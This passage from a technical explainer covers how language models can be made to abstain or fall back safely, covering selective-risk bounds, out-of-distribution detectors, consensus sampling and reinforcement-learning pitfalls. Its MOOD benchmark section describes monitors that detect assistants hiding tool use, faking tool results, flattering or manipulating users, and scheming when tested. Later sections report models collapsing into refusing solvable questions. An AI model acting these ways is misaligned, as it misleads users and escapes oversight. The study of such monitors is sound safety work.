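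Dong and Shinnou tested the procedure on seven models with up to 14 billion parameters, splitting the data at random 100 times. The eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model got 27.1% of a set of commonsense questions wrong when it had to answer them all. With a target error rate of 10% and the Clopper–Pearson bound, it answered 60.8% of them and got 9.0% of those wrong on average. Vicuna-13B, a weaker model, answered only 13.2% at the same target. At a target of 5%, the procedure found no threshold for Vicuna in 86 of the 100 splits, and in the other 14 the error rate averaged 5.5%.

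The theorem limits how often the whole procedure fails, and "unattainable" counts as a success. The failure rate can therefore be higher among the few splits that yield a threshold, so an average above the target in those 14 splits doesn't contradict the theorem. The theorem also requires a fixed list of candidate thresholds and dividing $\delta$ by $K$, but the experiments took the candidates from the calibration data and didn't divide $\delta$.

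The guarantee also depends on what counts as an error. For trivia questions with free-form answers, Dong and Shinnou counted an answer as correct if its similarity to the reference answer reached 0.6. Under a measure like this, a sentence that gives a dose as "250 mg" instead of "75 mg" might pass, because it differs from the reference in only one number.

### When the inputs change

The theorem assumes that calibration questions and future questions come from the same distribution, and that the model and its settings stay the same. A new version of the model or a new kind of question therefore requires a new calibration.

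Suppose the system with 60% coverage and 5% selective risk goes into service, and 30% of its traffic then becomes a new kind of input, such as transcripts from a faulty speech recogniser. The system accepts half of the new messages and gets 40% of its answers to them wrong. For every 1,000 messages, the result is:

| Kind of message | Received | Answered | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like the calibration set | 700 | 420 | 21 |
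| New | 300 | 150 | 60 |
| Total | 1,000 | 570 | 81 |

Selective risk is now 81/570, or about 14%, well above the guaranteed limit of 8%. Coverage has fallen only from 60% to 57%, so developers who monitored how often the system declined might not notice the increase in risk. The guarantee fails on the inputs for which they wanted a safe state.

The ranking can also fail. On Humanity's Last Exam, a harder set of expert questions, Sedoc and colleagues found that with weaker pairs of models, the accepted answers could be no more accurate than the rejected ones, or even less so. When the ranking is reversed, a stricter threshold increases selective risk. Recalibrating would require labelled examples of the new inputs, which developers don't have for a problem they didn't foresee.

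### Abstaining on arbitrary inputs

In *Beyond Perturbations*, Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020) prove a guarantee for programs that answer yes or no, which holds for any test inputs, even if an adversary chooses them. Suppose a medicine suits people within a single range of body weights, but nobody knows the limits of that range. In the training data, it suits everyone between 50 and 80 kg but not people who weigh 30 or 120 kg. The lower limit must be between 30 and 50 kg, and the upper limit between 80 and 120 kg. A program that declines to answer in these two gaps can avoid all errors, whatever weight it is given.

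With more complicated rules, declining wherever the training data leave any doubt can mean declining everything. The algorithm, called Rejectron, therefore also uses a batch of test inputs without their correct answers:

1. It trains a classifier on the labelled data.
2. It searches the same family of classifiers for a rival that agrees with the classifier on the training data but disagrees on many test inputs.
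3. It declines every input on which the two disagree.
4. It repeats the search among the remaining inputs until it finds no such rival.

The proof assumes that the true rule belongs to the family. If the classifier were still wrong on many of the inputs it accepts, the true rule would be a rival, and the search would not have ended. The algorithm needs the test inputs because an attacker who finds one message that the classifier gets wrong can send it a thousand times, and the copies look suspicious only as a group.

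Apart from logarithmic factors, the guaranteed limits on errors and needless rejections are proportional to $\sqrt{v/n}$. A rejection is needless if the input comes from the training distribution. Here $n$ is the number of training examples, which equals the number of test inputs, and $v$ is the family's VC dimension, a measure of its flexibility. The VC dimension is the largest number of examples for which the family can reproduce every possible pattern of labels, so $v$ is 2 for single ranges of body weight. Four times as much data roughly halves the limits, and Goldwasser and colleagues prove that no algorithm can improve on this rate in general. No algorithm can be guaranteed to answer most test inputs, since all of them may come from a different distribution.

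Kalai and Kanade (2021), in *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples*, return to Chow's fixed cost for declining. Their algorithm considers every classifier that fits the training data and declines the inputs that make its worst possible loss as small as it can be. If an error costs 1 and declining costs $d/L$, the average loss per test input satisfies

$$\text{expected loss} \leq \frac{d}{L}\,|P - Q|_{TV} + \frac{2v\log_2(3n)}{n}$$

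where $|P - Q|_{TV}$ is the total variation distance between the training distribution $P$ and the test distribution $Q$. It runs from 0, when they are identical, to 1, when they don't overlap. If 30% of the traffic is entirely new and the rest is unchanged, the distance is 0.3. With $d/L$ at 0.1, the first term is 0.03, which is what it would cost to decline exactly the new messages. The second term is the ordinary cost of learning from limited data. The bound is therefore as good as if someone had told the algorithm which messages were new.

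For the weight ranges, 10,000 training examples reduce the second term to about 0.006. A family as flexible as large neural networks could have a $v$ of a billion or more. With a million examples, the second term would then exceed 40,000. Since the loss can never exceed 1, the bound would be meaningless.

A chatbot would also have to meet several other conditions:

- **Yes-or-no output.** The theory fits a monitor that decides, for example, whether a dosage question lacks an amount. It doesn't fit the text of a reply.
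- **Stable answers.** The correct answer to an input must be the same in training and in use, which rules out questions such as "Who is the prime minister?"
- **A family containing the true rule.** If the best available classifier has an error rate of $\eta$, the total of errors and needless rejections can be on the order of $\sqrt{\eta}$, or about 10% when $\eta$ is 1%.
- **Access to current traffic.** Developers have yesterday's messages, but the first transcripts from a faulty recogniser need replies immediately. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest daily checks after the fact for some uses, which would find the fault but not protect the first users.
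- **Repeated training.** Each search for a rival requires the best-fitting classifier in the family, which is computationally hard even for some simple families.

*Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2024) gives the first efficient complete algorithms in this setting for several basic families, including halfspaces. Halfspaces divide inputs with a single flat boundary, so the theory is still far from covering language models. It also doesn't settle who is harmed when a model declines. Goldwasser and colleagues, like Kalai and Kanade, warn that rejections may fall mainly on groups missing from the training data, as they would on the Faroese cook. More representative data would help those users more than a well-founded refusal.

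### Consensus among several models

A different proposal compares several models and doesn't need training data. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, designed it for harmful content that nobody can find by inspecting the output, such as a secret message in an image or a planted flaw in a program. The developers choose $k$ models and assume that at least $s$ of them are safe, without knowing which. In each round, the algorithm picks a model at random, has it produce a reply $y$ and asks all the models how probable that reply was. It then accepts the reply with probability

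$$\frac{\text{average of the } s \text{ lowest probabilities of } y}{\text{average of all } k \text{ probabilities of } y}$$

If no reply passes within $R$ rounds, the algorithm abstains. Suppose $k$ is 3 and $s$ is 2. If the three models give a reply probabilities of 30%, 25% and 20%, it passes with a probability of 22.5/25, or 90%, which is the average of the two lowest probabilities divided by the average of all three. If one model gives a reply a probability of 60% and the others give it 1% and 2%, it passes only 7% of the time, because only one model is likely to produce it.

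Kalai and colleagues prove that the risk of an unsafe reply is at most $R$ times the average risk of the $s$ safest models, where $R$ is the number of rounds. If those models average one unsafe reply in 1,000, the risk with ten rounds is at most 1%. This bound holds for each prompt separately, including unfamiliar ones, provided the $s$ models are safe on that prompt.

Limiting how often the algorithm abstains requires two further assumptions, that most of the models are safe and that the safe models' replies overlap. The overlap is the sum, over all possible replies, of the lowest probability that any safe model gives each reply. With three models, two of them safe and overlapping by 0.2, the probability of abstaining after $R$ rounds is at most $0.9^R$. This limit is 35% for ten rounds and 12% for 20, but going from ten to 20 rounds also doubles the limit on risk to 2%. In a small test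 with 30 image prompts, one of three sources hid a credit card number in every picture it produced. The algorithm never returned one of those pictures, and its abstention rate fell from 37% with one round to zero with four.

The algorithm would help with confusing input when models fail in different ways. If each model invents a different winner of the 1940 Olympic marathon, which was never run, their replies barely overlap and the algorithm will probably abstain. It doesn't protect against an error that all the models share. If a speech recogniser transcribes a dose of "fifteen" as "fifty", every model receives the same wrong number, so their agreement is no evidence that the dose is right.

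The algorithm may also abstain on clear questions that need long replies, because even two good models seldom word an explanation alike, and their overlap can shrink exponentially with length. Kalai and colleagues expect more overlap for constrained outputs such as yes-or-no decisions. A chatbot might therefore use consensus to choose between answering, asking a question and giving the emergency number, and let one model write the text. The developers would still need several independently built models and access to the probabilities they assign to one another's outputs.

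The method also treats abstention as safe by definition, which amounts to setting $d$ to zero in Chow's rule. For a parent with an urgent question and no other source of help, the 35% abstention rate in the example could be the larger danger.

*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) criticises the algorithm for abstaining too often and proposes a version that never abstains. If all $R$ rounds fail, it chooses one of the rejected replies, based on the probabilities the models gave them. Its risk bound includes a term for such replies, which becomes negligible with enough rounds that one nearly always succeeds. But if the models agree so little that a round succeeds only once in 1,000 tries, 20 rounds will all fail 98% of the time. The user then nearly always receives a rejected reply, and the bound gives almost no assurance that it is safe.

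## Detecting that an input is beyond the model

Every threshold needs a score that rises when an input is beyond the model. Developers can compute one from the words of the message, the model's internal activity or its replies. Researchers usually grade such scores by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen problem input scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one. An AUROC of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than chance. Below 0.5, normal inputs tend to score higher than problem inputs.

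### Improbable text

*Perplexity* measures how improbable a text is for a language model, averaged over the tokens:

$$\text{PPL}(x) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\ln p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})\right)$$

If every token has a probability of one in ten, the perplexity is 10, whether the message has five tokens or 50. Every long message is improbable as a whole, but perplexity averages over the tokens, so length alone doesn't raise it. Random characters usually have a high perplexity, and so does Faroese if the model used to compute the perplexity was trained only on English.

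Averaging also hides small faults. If a speech recogniser writes "fifty" for "fifteen" in a 30-token message, and "fifty" is half as probable at that point, the perplexity rises by 2.3%, far less than the ordinary difference between two clear messages. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Perplexity by PLM Is Unreliable for Evaluating Text Quality*, found that short texts tend to have a higher perplexity than long ones, that repeated passages lower it, and that punctuation can change it a lot. A terse but clear request may therefore cause a false alarm, while a transcript that repeats one phrase goes undetected.

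Developers can also compute the perplexity of the reply. Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, did this with a model they had trained to summarise BBC articles. The AUROC for detecting articles from CNN and the Daily Mail was 0.424, slightly worse than chance, because their summaries tended to have lower perplexity than summaries of BBC articles. The model sometimes summarised a CNN article as "All images are copyrighted", a fluent sentence unrelated to the news. More generally, *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows that a confident but wrong model can have lower perplexity than a less confident, more accurate one.

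### Distance from familiar activations

As a model processes text, each layer produces a list of numbers called *activations*. Developers can record these for a set of familiar messages and measure how far a new message falls from them. The usual measure is the Mahalanobis distance, which Ren and colleagues write as

$$\text{MD}(z) = (z-\mu)^{T}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(z-\mu)$$

Here $z$ is the list of activations for the new message, $\mu$ is the average over the familiar messages, and $\Sigma$ is their covariance matrix, which records how much the activations vary and how they vary together. (Strictly, the formula gives the square of the distance.) Suppose there are only two activations, which vary independently with standard deviations of 10 and 1. A message that differs from the average by 5 in the first activation adds 0.25 to the score, while the same difference in the second adds 25, because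 the second activation hardly ever differs from its average by that much.

For the BBC model, the distance of an article's activations detected CNN and Daily Mail articles with an AUROC of 0.651. Subtracting the distance to a broad sample of web text raised this to 0.828, and applying the corrected measure to the summaries gave 0.958. Forum posts and chat dialogues were easier to detect, with AUROCs of at least 0.97 for all these versions. But in a similar test on translation, no method exceeded 0.511 on legal texts. Ren and colleagues noticed that these texts shared more of their individual words with the training data than any other test set did.

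Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that no adjustment to the formula can fix such failures. They trained an image classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The AUROC for detecting the dogs was only 0.537, because the network could tell cats from trucks without representing what separates cats from dogs. Keeping only the most revealing activations doesn't solve the problem, since which ones are revealing depends on the unfamiliar data. When the team kept those that best exposed one set of unfamiliar images, detection of two other sets got worse. They worked mainly with image classifiers, and a language model represents far more distinctions, but the same limitation applies. The distance shows whether a message is unusual in the respects that the network represents, and the message may be confusing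 in other respects.

### Answers that vary

A model that is guessing may guess differently each time. The best-known score based on this idea is *semantic entropy*. In the version that *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) describes, the model answers the same question five times with some randomness, and a second program groups the answers that mean the same thing. The score is

$$SE = -\sum_{c} p_c \ln p_c$$

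where $p_c$ is the share of answers in group $c$. If all five name the same winner of the 1940 Olympic marathon, the entropy is 0. If three agree and the other two each name somebody else, it is 0.95.

The score misses any error the model repeats. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, the average entropy was 0.060 for right answers and 0.115 for wrong ones, but the two groups overlapped so much that the AUROC was only 0.58. The models had evidently learned the misconceptions and stated them consistently. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) examined answers to which two small models gave a probability of at least 95%. Agreement among ten samples separated right answers from wrong ones with AUROCs of only 0.535 and 0.516, and over 68% of the confident errors persisted through all the samples. The spread of probability among the next-token candidates separated them somewhat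 better, with AUROCs of 0.686 and 0.732.

Rewording the question catches some errors that repeating it does not. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) distinguishes errors that vanish under at least one equivalent wording, which show up as disagreement between the answers, from errors that persist under all of them, which do not.

Entropy computed from token probabilities also can't distinguish "I don't know" from a correct fact, according to *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026), because a model trained to decline produces both with equal certainty. This matters little when entropy is used to trigger a safe state, because a model that says "I don't know" has already declined.

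### Answers that survive damage

Gupta, Kaur and colleagues (2025), in *Polysemantic Dropout*, damage the model on purpose. *Dropout* means switching off some of a network's units, or neurons. Their hypothesis is that a specialised model stores its own subject redundantly, so its answers there should survive more damage. The method has four steps:

1. The model answers the question normally.
2. Software switches off more and more of the most active neurons in one layer, up to 30, until a second model judges that the answer's meaning has changed.
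3. The smaller the fraction of neurons needed, the higher the question's strangeness score. The software compares this score with those of a calibration set of familiar questions.
4. It repeats the process in two other layers and combines the results.

The comparison in step 3 produces a *p-value*:

$$p = \frac{(\text{calibration questions at least as strange}) + 1}{(\text{calibration questions}) + 1}$$

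If 30 of 999 familiar questions are at least as strange as the new one, $p$ is 31/1,000, or 3.1%, and a detector with a 5% threshold flags the new question. As long as the familiar questions the model receives in use resemble the calibration set, the detector should, in theory, falsely flag at most 5% of them.

For a model specialised in eye medicine, the AUROC was 0.83 on questions about COVID-19 and 0.91 on general medical exam questions. For a mental health model, it was 0.95 and 0.96. The mental health model's false alarms exceeded the theoretical limit at some of the looser settings, which Gupta and colleagues attribute to unrepresentative calibration data.

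For one layer of the eye model, the AUROC on the COVID-19 questions was 0.53 using the score and 0.77 using the p-value calculated from it. This gap is puzzling because turning a score into a p-value can't reorder the questions, apart from ties. Some other difference between the two versions must account for most of it. The method also needs many extra runs for each question and a set subject for the model to stay within, which a general chatbot doesn't have.

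### Stated confidence

The easiest signal to get is the model's own stated confidence. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol rated its confidence between 90 and 100 on nearly all its answers. Its average rating was about 98, but only about 82% of the answers were right. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 gave more varied ratings, which were closer to its actual accuracy.

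A model's probability estimates may rank questions usefully even when they are much too high. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra pick 100 open conjectures in geometry that it gave itself at least an even chance of settling. It was highly overconfident, but more often than not it had given higher probabilities to the conjectures it settled than to those it didn't. Human performance is not a demanding standard here, since two of the 15 models tested by ffrench-Constant and colleagues had better Brier scores than the human tester.

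### Matching signals to inputs

The table combines these results with some inference, since few studies have tested every signal on every kind of input.

| Signal | Inputs it can catch | Inputs it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| **Perplexity** | Random characters, or a language missing from the reference text | One wrong word in a long message |
| **Distance of activations** | A subject or format unlike the reference messages | Anything new in a respect the network doesn't represent |
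| **Disagreement** | Obscure facts on which the model's guesses vary | Misconceptions that the model repeats |
| **Dropout tolerance** | Questions outside a specialised model's subject | Probably, unanswerable questions within that subject |
| **Stated confidence** | Questions that the model rates as hard | Errors that it makes with high confidence |

The dog owner's message, which says "fifty" kilos instead of "fifteen", may not set off any of these triggers. Each sample gives the same answer, 250 mg, and removing a few neurons is unlikely to change it. Detecting the error would require information from outside the sentence, such as an earlier remark that the dog is a terrier.

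### The MOOD benchmark

Developers often run a safety classifier, or *guard model*, alongside a chatbot to flag harmful conversations. Testing one on new kinds of failure is hard because its developers have usually trained it on every kind they know. In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) therefore trained their own classifiers on about 85,000 conversations that left out seven known kinds of failure. Their benchmark, MOOD, measures how many of the left-out failures the monitors catch.

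Four of the seven kinds involve unusual prompts:

- *Jailbreaks* are prompts designed to get round a model's safety training.
- In the "missing tools" set, the assistant pretends that a software function exists or has worked.
- In the "hidden tool use" set, it conceals actions it has taken.
- In the "insecure code" set, it writes programs with security holes.

The other three pair ordinary prompts with abnormal replies: extreme flattery, attempts to control the user, and scheming, in which the assistant uses its written reasoning to note that it is being tested and to plan long-term harm.

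The team combined the classifier with detectors of unfamiliarity by adding their scores:

$$S_{\text{combined}}(x) = S_{\text{guard}}(x) + \lambda\, S_{\text{OOD}}(x)$$

They chose the largest weight $\lambda$ that didn't reduce detection of the familiar kinds of harm. They then set each monitor's threshold so that it flagged 1% of familiar, safe conversations. The table shows the resulting *recall*, the share of bad conversations flagged, for monitors built on Google's Gemma 2 model with nine billion parameters.

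| Test set | Classifier alone | With Mahalanobis distance | With distance and perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar kinds of harm | 90.8% | 91.3% | 91.1% |
| Controlling the user | 82.7% | 87.8% | 89.7% |
| Extreme flattery | 49.9% | 53.8% | 59.9% |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 64.7% | 70.0% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 47.7% | 51.4% |
| Hidden tool use | 2.8% | 8.5% | 2.2% |
| Missing tools | 0.6% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
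| Insecure code | 0.0% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| **Published average** | 38.8% | 44.8% | 45.7% |

The main result is that average recall rose from 39% to 45%, but these averages include the familiar kinds of harm. For the seven unseen kinds alone, average recall works out to 31.3% for the classifier, 38.1% with the distance and 39.2% with both detectors, so the gain is slightly larger but recall is lower.

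Adding detectors also improved results more than enlarging the classifier did. In Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, adding both detectors to the 1.5-billion-parameter classifier raised its published average from 29.3% to 36.7%, while a classifier about 20 times larger reached 36.0% without them. The two detectors helped the largest Gemma model less, together adding only 0.4 points. Feng and colleagues suspect that they trained that model with unsuitable settings.

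Perplexity, added without the distance measure, raised recall most for jailbreaks, from 46.3% to 61.1%. It also helped with flattery, where many of the words are unusual. In the conversations about software functions, only a few tokens are odd, so they have little effect on the average. An ensemble of five classifiers, which should disagree when a conversation is unfamiliar, did slightly worse than a single classifier because its members nearly always agreed.

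MOOD mostly tests for misbehaviour by the assistant, whereas a safe state for confusing input needs a trigger for messages the model can't handle. The benchmark is still useful evidence because it shows how well signals of unfamiliarity detect problems nobody prepared the monitor for.

### Harmless but unfamiliar

The team also machine-translated 500 harmless conversations into Swahili. The classifier alone flagged none of them. The monitor flagged 10.9% with perplexity and 98.4% with Mahalanobis distance. The 1% false-alarm rate applied only to conversations like those used to set the threshold. With Mahalanobis distance, a Swahili speaker would have been shut out of almost every conversation, like the Faroese cook.

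Adding 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the distance detector's reference data reduced the false alarms to 7.6%, and average recall stayed at 44.8%. The fix needs little data, but for each group of users the developers overlooked, someone has to notice the problem and collect the examples.

*Trust the Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) goes further and uses no harmful examples, training its system only on about 40,000 safe prompts. Three programs turn each prompt into a list of numbers, and the system flags a new prompt if it lies too far from its safe neighbours. With the threshold set to catch 95% of the offensive posts in the OffensEval collection, the system wrongly flagged 2.0% of safe prompts. The paper contrasts this with 75.2% for DuoGuard, a specialised classifier, but its results also include a better competitor, the Perspective API, at 51.7%.

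The method was much weaker against subtle attacks, since a harmful request in ordinary words can look typical. On BeaverTails, a set of harmful requests, catching 95% of them meant flagging at least 78% of safe prompts.

Ganguly and colleagues also report that a system trained on English worked almost equally well in more than 14 languages. But they compared harmful text in those languages with safe prompts from their own collection, which they describe as English, so a detector that flagged all German text would also do well on this test. Given the Swahili result, developers should check how the system treats harmless German text before using it as a trigger.

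### Ten thousand false alarms

An AUROC or a recall figure doesn't show how many alarms will be real, because that depends on how rare the problem is. Suppose a chatbot has one million conversations, of which 1,000 are truly beyond the model. These numbers are illustrative. A monitor with 45% recall and a 1% false-alarm rate would produce:

| | Conversations | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
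| Beyond the model | 1,000 | 450 | 550 |
| Within its abilities | 999,000 | 9,990 | 989,010 |

Of the 10,440 alarms, only 450 are real, or about one in 23. If 10,000 of the harmless conversations were in Swahili and the monitor flagged 98.4% of them, the false alarms would nearly double.

Whether this is acceptable depends on the fallback. If an alarm leads to a short clarifying question, 9,990 people lose a few seconds each. If it leads to a call with a nurse, the queue fills with people who didn't need one. A second check on the flagged conversations could help. If it had the same error rates and its errors were independent of the first monitor's, it would leave about 203 real alarms and 100 false ones. But it would also dismiss more than half of the real cases the first monitor found, and detectors that use similar signals rarely fail independently.

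Benchmarks can hide the problem by including as many bad inputs as good ones. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* tested its entropy score on 100 questions whose answers a model could have learned and 100 whose answers it couldn't have. The paper warns that developers must reset the thresholds for such scores on data from the setting where they will use them.

### Signals inside the model

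The detectors so far add a judgement from outside, but the model's own computation may already distinguish questions it can answer from those it can't. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, measured this just before the model wrote its first token. At that point, it has given every token in its vocabulary a raw score, called a *logit*, and higher logits mean higher probabilities. The team collected the tokens that begin expressions such as "I don't know" or "insufficient evidence" into a set $\mathcal{A}$ and put all the others into a set $\mathcal{C}$. The *commit-abstain margin* is the gap between the strongest token in each:

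$$\Delta(x) = \max_{t \in \mathcal{C}} z_t(x) - \max_{t \in \mathcal{A}} z_t(x)$$

where $z_t(x)$ is the logit of token $t$ for the input $x$. A positive margin favours answering and a negative one favours abstaining. Under the standard conversion from logits, the answering token is $e^{\Delta}$ times as probable as the abstaining one. For one unanswerable question, the margin was 3.25, which makes the answering token about 26 times as probable.

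The team tested ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on three sets of questions, some of which had no answer or lacked the necessary information. The sign of the margin matched what the models did next in 97.6% of cases. When used to tell answerable from unanswerable questions, the margin had an average AUROC of 0.811 (range 0.640 to 0.913), but it favoured answering for 27% of the unanswerable questions.

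So the margin was usually lower for unanswerable questions, but often not low enough to change the reply. To find out why, Nguyen and colleagues split it into contributions from the parts of the network:

$$\Delta(x) = \kappa(x) + \sum_{k} v_k(x)$$

Each $v_k$ is how much one component pushes the model towards answering (positive) or abstaining (negative), and $\kappa$ collects the remaining terms. The components are attention heads, which move information between tokens, and the blocks that process each token's information. The researchers then attached an adjustable gate to each component and trained the gates to widen the difference between answerable and unanswerable questions. A small share of the components, 5.2% in the median model, had a consistent effect on the decision. The researchers call these components the Commit-Abstain Circuit.

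The components that promote answering tend to come earlier in the network. For unanswerable questions, the running total rose towards answering through about the first 80% of the layers, whether or not the model eventually abstained. Later components then lowered it sharply in the cases where the model abstained, but acted too late or too weakly in the cases where it answered.

Strengthening the correcting components is a crude remedy. At moderate strengths, it reduced answers to unanswerable questions from 29.6% to 19.7% but raised needless abstentions from 32.0% to 41.5%. Some unsupported answers remained even when the researchers amplified them a thousandfold.

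A small classifier that received each component's contribution separately decided correctly in 81.4% of cases, against 69.2% for the sign of the margin, and cut needless abstentions to 12.7%. Semantic entropy did little better than chance on the same questions, and for some models worse. A rate of 12.7% is still far too high for everyday use, because it would mean about 127,000 needless abstentions in the base-rate example. Developers would therefore have to set a stricter threshold and miss more real cases.

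### Recognising a problem and acting on it

Reasoning models show a similar gap. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested five of them on mathematical problems with a fatal flaw, such as a missing quantity or an undefined operation. The models were told to write "I don't know" if a problem lacked information, and did so for between 17% and 54% of the flawed problems. Otherwise, they invented the missing detail, such as a delivery charge of $9.99, or kept reasoning until they reached the length limit.

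The team interrupted the models during their reasoning and asked for an answer. In more than half of the cases that would have run to the limit, the model correctly abstained at least once when interrupted. The team also asked the models why the problem was unanswerable, and they often identified the flaw. This is weaker evidence, because the question reveals that the problem has a flaw.

Their third test avoids this difficulty. They trained *probes*, simple classifiers that read a model's activations, to separate solvable from unsolvable problems. By the end of the reasoning, most probes were right more than 80% of the time. The activations therefore contained usable information about the flaw even when the final answer did not reflect it.

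Similarly, models have internal information about their accuracy that their stated confidence fails to reflect. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* found that accuracy and stated confidence lie along almost perpendicular directions in the activations, so changing one hardly affects the other.

None of this means that a model is aware of its confusion and hides it, because a probe learns from labelled examples and can pick up any pattern that accompanies unsolvable problems, even one the model doesn't use. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) concludes that internal states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling knowledge rather than whether its answer is true. If so, a misconception that the model recalls easily could look the same as a fact. Nguyen and colleagues limit their findings to unanswerable questions, not wrong answers to answerable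 ones.

Where the signal exists, it still has to change the model's behaviour. Liu and colleagues used software to connect the two. A probe checked the model's activations after each stretch of reasoning, and when it indicated an unsolvable problem, the software inserted a strict instruction to stop and write "I don't know" if information was missing.

With one eight-billion-parameter model, this raised correct abstention on flawed problems from 16.9% to 60.9%, while accuracy on sound problems fell only from 62.0% to 60.9%. With the early stop but not the instruction, the model abstained on only 26.1% of the flawed problems and invented missing details more often than before.

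Such a connection requires access to the activations. The model's developer has this access, as does anyone who runs a downloadable model, but a company that rents a model over the internet usually receives only text and sometimes token probabilities. If the service permits it, the company can interrupt the reasoning at intervals and act when the provisional answer is "I don't know". In the same eight-billion-parameter model, this cruder method raised correct abstention to 53.1%, but accuracy on answerable problems dropped to 58.1%.

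## Training a model to fall back

Software that interrupts a model's reasoning does not change the model's own tendencies. Developers who control post-training can try to train the model to write "I don't know" without that software, but the rewards they normally use favour guessing.

### The incentive to guess

Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 2% chance of being right earns 0.02 points on average, while abstaining earns none. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that abstaining is never the best response under such grading, whatever the test-taker believes about the answer. This is because at least one answer always has some chance of earning the point.

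"Why Language Models Hallucinate" also reviews ten widely used tests of language models. Nine grade replies as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a scale from 1 to 10, but may still rank an honest "I don't know" below a fair reply with invented details. A developer who picks the model version with the best scores will therefore tend to pick one that guesses.

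In reinforcement learning, the model produces several responses to each task, a program scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring responses more probable. If only correct answers earn a reward, training sometimes reinforces a lucky guess but never an abstention.

Kalai and colleagues propose stating a required confidence $t$ in a test's instructions and deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. If $t$ is 0.9, the deduction is nine points, and an answer with a 90% chance of being right earns $0.9 - 0.1 \times 9 = 0$ on average, the same as abstaining. This is Chow's rule written as an exam instruction. Developers can use the same scores as training rewards, but a model trained on them may not learn to follow the rule.

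### Collapse into always falling back

In *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) give a reward of 1 for success, $c$ for a fallback and 0 for an error, where $c$ is between 0 and 1. An attempt that succeeds with probability $q$ earns $q$ on average, so falling back is better when $q$ is below $c$. A higher $c$ should therefore produce a more cautious model.

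The standard way to train on such rewards is a *policy gradient* method, which repeatedly adjusts the model's weights to increase the average reward,

$$J = p_S + c\,p_F$$

where $p_S$ and $p_F$ are the probabilities of success and fallback, and $p_E$ is the probability of an error. The team tried this on a small neural network that moves through a maze. Reaching the goal within 50 steps is a success, and hitting a wall or running out of time is an error. A clear passage also leads to a safe square, which counts as the fallback. With $c$ at 0.4, two common policy gradient methods produced a network that always went to the safe square and never reached the goal. This happened within a few updates.

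The value of $c$ made a large difference. With one method, the network collapsed in this way at every tested value from 0.3 upwards, and at 0.1 it stopped using the safe square. At 0.2, close to the network's initial success rate, it kept solving some mazes but soon stopped improving.

At the start of training, the network solves only about a fifth of the mazes, so a safe square worth 0.4 is the better choice. The more often the network goes there, the fewer mazes it attempts and the fewer successes it has to learn from. The updates also get weaker. Arora and colleagues prove that as any one outcome approaches certainty, the gradient shrinks at least in proportion to the probability left for the other outcomes. When the network falls back 99.9% of the time, the updates barely push it back towards the goal.

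Developers often add a penalty for moving too far from the original model, which might be expected to prevent the collapse. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, explain why it may not. They treat the decision to answer as a switch with a setting $v$, where the probability of answering is $\sigma(v) = 1/(1+e^{-v})$. The pull of the reward and the pull of the penalty both contain the factor

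$$\sigma(v)\,(1-\sigma(v))$$

This is 0.25 when the model answers half the time and about 0.01 when it answers 1% of the time, so both forces weaken as the model's answer rate approaches zero.

Their analysis also explains why a model stops answering questions it can solve. If the model could learn whether to abstain on each question separately, training would settle close to Chow's rule. But a real model uses the same weights for all questions, so training it to abstain on those it can't solve also pushes it to abstain on the rest. In one experiment, a model with 1.5 billion parameters took fewer than ten updates to stop answering questions it could still solve.

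The usual chart of average reward can hide the fact that a model is learning not to answer. If a right answer scores +1, a wrong one gets a penalty and abstaining scores 0, a poor model's average reward starts below zero and climbs towards zero as it stops answering. A developer who watches only the reward sees steady improvement, so the chart also has to show coverage, the share of questions the model answers.

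Some methods also distort the penalty. GRPO, one of the two methods that failed in the maze, divides each reward's difference from the group average by the spread of rewards in the group. If seven of eight responses abstain and one is wrong, the wrong answer gets an adjusted score of about −2.6 whether the penalty is 1 or 100. Che and colleagues show that when answers become this rare, the method in effect replaces every penalty with 1. A penalty of 4.5, meant to make the model answer only when it is at least 82% confident, would then train it to answer at 50% confidence.

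### An objective that keeps pushing towards success

Arora and colleagues replace the average reward with

$$J_{\text{new}} = (1-c)\log p_S + c\log(1-p_E)$$

and call the resulting method GracefulRL. The first term falls without limit as success becomes impossible, and the second does the same as errors become certain. With $c$ at 0, only success counts. As $c$ approaches 1, avoiding errors becomes all that matters.

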